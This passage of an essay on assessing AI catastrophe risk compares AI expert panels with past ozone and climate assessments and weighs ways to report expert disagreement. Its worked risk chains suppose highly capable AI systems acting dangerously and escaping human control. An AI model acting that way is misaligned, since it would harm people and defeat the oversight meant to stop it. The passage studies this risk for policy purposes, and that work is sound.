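The arithmetic mean of the two totals is about 12%, and the geometric mean, √(0.24 × 0.001), is about 1.5%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.3, or 4.7%. People use all three methods, but no one on the panel holds any of the resulting estimates.

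The choice of averaging method can change a decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of failure at the last step, and the government will pay for it if it reduces the total risk by at least one percentage point. The concerned camp expects a reduction of 12 points and the sceptical camp 0.05. The government would buy the safeguard if it relied on the arithmetic mean of the two camps' risk estimates, which falls by about 6 points, but not if it relied on the geometric mean, which falls by about 0.8. A panel that published only one average would therefore make the government's decision by choosing the formula, and few readers would notice that choice.

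If the panel publishes the table instead, readers can see where evidence would help. The camps differ by a factor of eight on the first step, six on the second and five on the third. If new AI systems led the sceptics to accept 0.8 for the first step, their total would rise from 0.1% to 0.8%. The gap between the camps would shrink from 240-fold to 30-fold, and the remaining disagreement would be about how the systems behave and whether people could stop them.

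The table can also expose mistakes in each camp's reasoning. The sceptics may have given 0.1 to the last step because people usually manage to control their machines. But that step assumes that very capable systems are already acting dangerously, and the sceptics might find 0.5 more reasonable in that situation, which would raise their total fivefold to 0.5%. A long chain can also make a danger look small, since six steps with a probability of 0.7 each multiply to only 12%. The concerned camp may have chosen high values because a vivid story makes every step seem likely. If there are other routes to catastrophe, both totals are too low.

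The institute's 2026 survey partly separated the steps. It asked for forecasts under both slow and rapid AI progress, so experts who disagreed about the pace could still be compared on the danger. Their written reasons differed on the last step, with some expecting smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity and others doubting there would be time.

### How close AI is to early ozone science

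AI assessors have to judge systems that nobody has built, much as the ozone panels of the 1970s had to judge a danger that their instruments could not yet detect. AI companies also control some of the evidence, including many of the test results and usage records, as CFC manufacturers controlled the production figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures.

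But the ozone chemists had an agreed theory. People who disputed the size of the ozone loss used the same catalytic cycle, and a laboratory could measure a rate coefficient that was in doubt. No equation connects an AI system's test score with the chance that people will lose control of it. Jackson and colleagues note that such tests are better at showing whether a capability exists than how likely or harmful its use would be. Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is therefore structural, which is the kind panels have always found hardest to report.

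AI also changes while people are assessing it. A chlorine atom reacted the same way in 1987 as in 1974, so old measurements remained useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a new measurement put the figure at 3.1 hours. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

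Opinions about the longer term changed more slowly. In the same survey, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's expected impact by 2040, as they had nine months earlier, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over those nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. People who already expected fast progress had little reason to change their answers when it came, so these small changes don't necessarily show stubbornness.

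Another difference is that many of the leading experts work for the developers. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

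The CFC companies mostly argued that the danger was smaller than others feared, so readers knew which way to discount their claims. Claims by an AI developer's employee are harder to adjust for, because a warning may invite regulation that hurts the company but may also make its product seem powerful. A panel that left these people out would lose a lot of knowledge, as the ozone organisers found when they excluded prominent campaigners.

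### The case against copying the IPCC

When the IPCC began in 1988, it had a measured rise in carbon dioxide, well-tested physics of how the gas traps heat, and models that scientists could check against past temperatures. Its authors could agree on a lot because they shared this evidence. AI assessors have no past catastrophe to check a model against, and Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk.

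A consensus report on AI would therefore tend to focus on smaller, measurable harms and give the least coverage to catastrophe, the outcome governments most need to understand. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants to borrow from the IPCC but accepts the criticism that seeking consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and may play down extreme ones. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Even with decades of physics to draw on, the IPCC left accelerating ice loss out of its main sea-level table in 2007.

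The comparison can also be unfair to sceptics. People who doubted global warming in the 1990s were arguing against measured gases and an established mechanism, whereas people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe are questioning whether the mechanism exists. Treating the two groups as alike assumes that it does. Credible warnings can also reverse within a few years, as when forecasts of the effect of supersonic aircraft on ozone changed from loss to gain and back.

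In all three older fields, broad agreement came more than ten years after the first assessments. If governments waited that long for AI experts to agree, they would be regulating very different systems from the ones the experts first assessed.

I find no good answer to these objections in the IPCC's procedures, which were designed for a field whose scientists already agreed on the basic physics.

 

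These objections carry much less weight against the smaller, earlier panels. Charney's group answered one narrow question in weeks, and the acid rain panel printed Singer's dissent under his own name. Neither practice requires experts to agree about the danger.

### Consensus at a research conference

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, should organise scientific consensus on AI policy. He suggests a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. His plan copies the IPCC's wide participation and repeated discussion but would start with narrower questions, such as which tests of AI systems are valid and whether rules should apply above a certain amount of computing power.

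The narrow questions are the best part of the plan because researchers who disagree completely about extinction can still agree that a test does not measure what its designers intended. But readers may mistake agreement about tests for agreement about the risk.

Bommasani expects people to object that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them together. The comparison is only partly convincing, because climate scientists had shared the same basic physics, and much the same range for climate sensitivity, since 1979. He also replies, more convincingly, that people who disagree about an answer can often agree on how to reduce the uncertainty.

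The conference also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, where many of its participants work. Bommasani thinks it could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer can step aside from a single paper, and a consensus on computing thresholds would affect every large developer at once. The CFC manufacturers' association had a similar problem when it funded research while arguing against regulation.

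### Several reports instead of one

Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis prefer several complementary reports by different contributors, because countries have different priorities and expertise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises their plan. A UN panel would involve policymakers, and would cover both the risks and the benefits of AI to interest as many countries as possible. The *International AI Safety Report* would keep focusing on the risks of advanced systems. Governments have since set up a similar arrangement.

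Bommasani warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus can fragment it, and the ozone reports of around 1980 support his warning. But those reports addressed the same question, whereas Pouget and Dennis want a division of labour. Their plan can work as long as the reports cover different subjects, but the two existing reports already overlap on loss of control. One describes the experts' disagreement about it and the other omits that disagreement, so a government can cite whichever report it prefers. Somebody would have to compare them publicly, as Brasseur did for ozone.

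### Mapping the arguments

*Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (Hahn, Madsen and Reed, 2022) proposes a way to report a dispute without first resolving it. Volunteers would read the research and map the claims, the evidence for each and the objections. The leading figures on each side would correct the map. A much wider group of researchers would then rate the arguments and the competing theories, and policymakers would receive the map and the ratings.

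This combines the parallel texts of the US–Canada acid rain groups with the separate opinions in the 1995 climate interviews. It also improves on the acid rain texts because researchers would not have to answer as national delegates. For AI catastrophe, the map could have a branch for each of the three steps in the example, so a researcher could accept the argument about capabilities but reject the one about control.

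Hahn and colleagues tried only the map-building part, using four papers on whether people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They found that no mapping method is neutral and different analysts may see different structures in the same text. Whoever draws the map therefore has some of the power that those who drafted *Changing Climate* had over its synthesis. The poll could be manipulated. Industry groups once sent the IPCC identical comments under different names, and an open vote on AI risk would tempt campaigners on both sides to try something similar.

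### Comparing independent risk models

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted several groups to build separate models of how AI could cause harm, and one body to compare the results. Each model would break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each step, a method engineers developed for nuclear power stations. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* also compared results from several models, which its contributors ran on the same scenarios.

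Models can be useful even when their estimates differ. If one predicts $1 billion of damage a year from AI-assisted hacking and another predicts $10 billion, both may still rank the same safeguard first. If their rankings differ, the assessment body can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

The main risk is false agreement caused by shared inputs, as happened when the aircraft modellers used the same rate coefficient. AI risk models could share test scores, or estimates from language models, which some researchers now use in place of human experts. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8%, while human researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The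 models probably agree because they learned from much of the same text, so their narrow range is weak evidence about the true risk.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, because they can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Nobody can yet weight models of AI catastrophe this way, and an unweighted average would hide the disagreement that the separate models were meant to reveal.

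The workshop's participants expected governments and companies that preferred low estimates to put pressure on such a body. The participants wanted it to record the assumptions behind each number and to revise a model when an important assumption failed, instead of waiting for a fixed date. They also thought that experiments could test parts of a model. In one kind of trial, some novices attempt a hacking task with an AI system, others attempt it without one, and researchers compare the results. This can correct the estimate for one step, but it cannot show whether the model omits another route to disaster.
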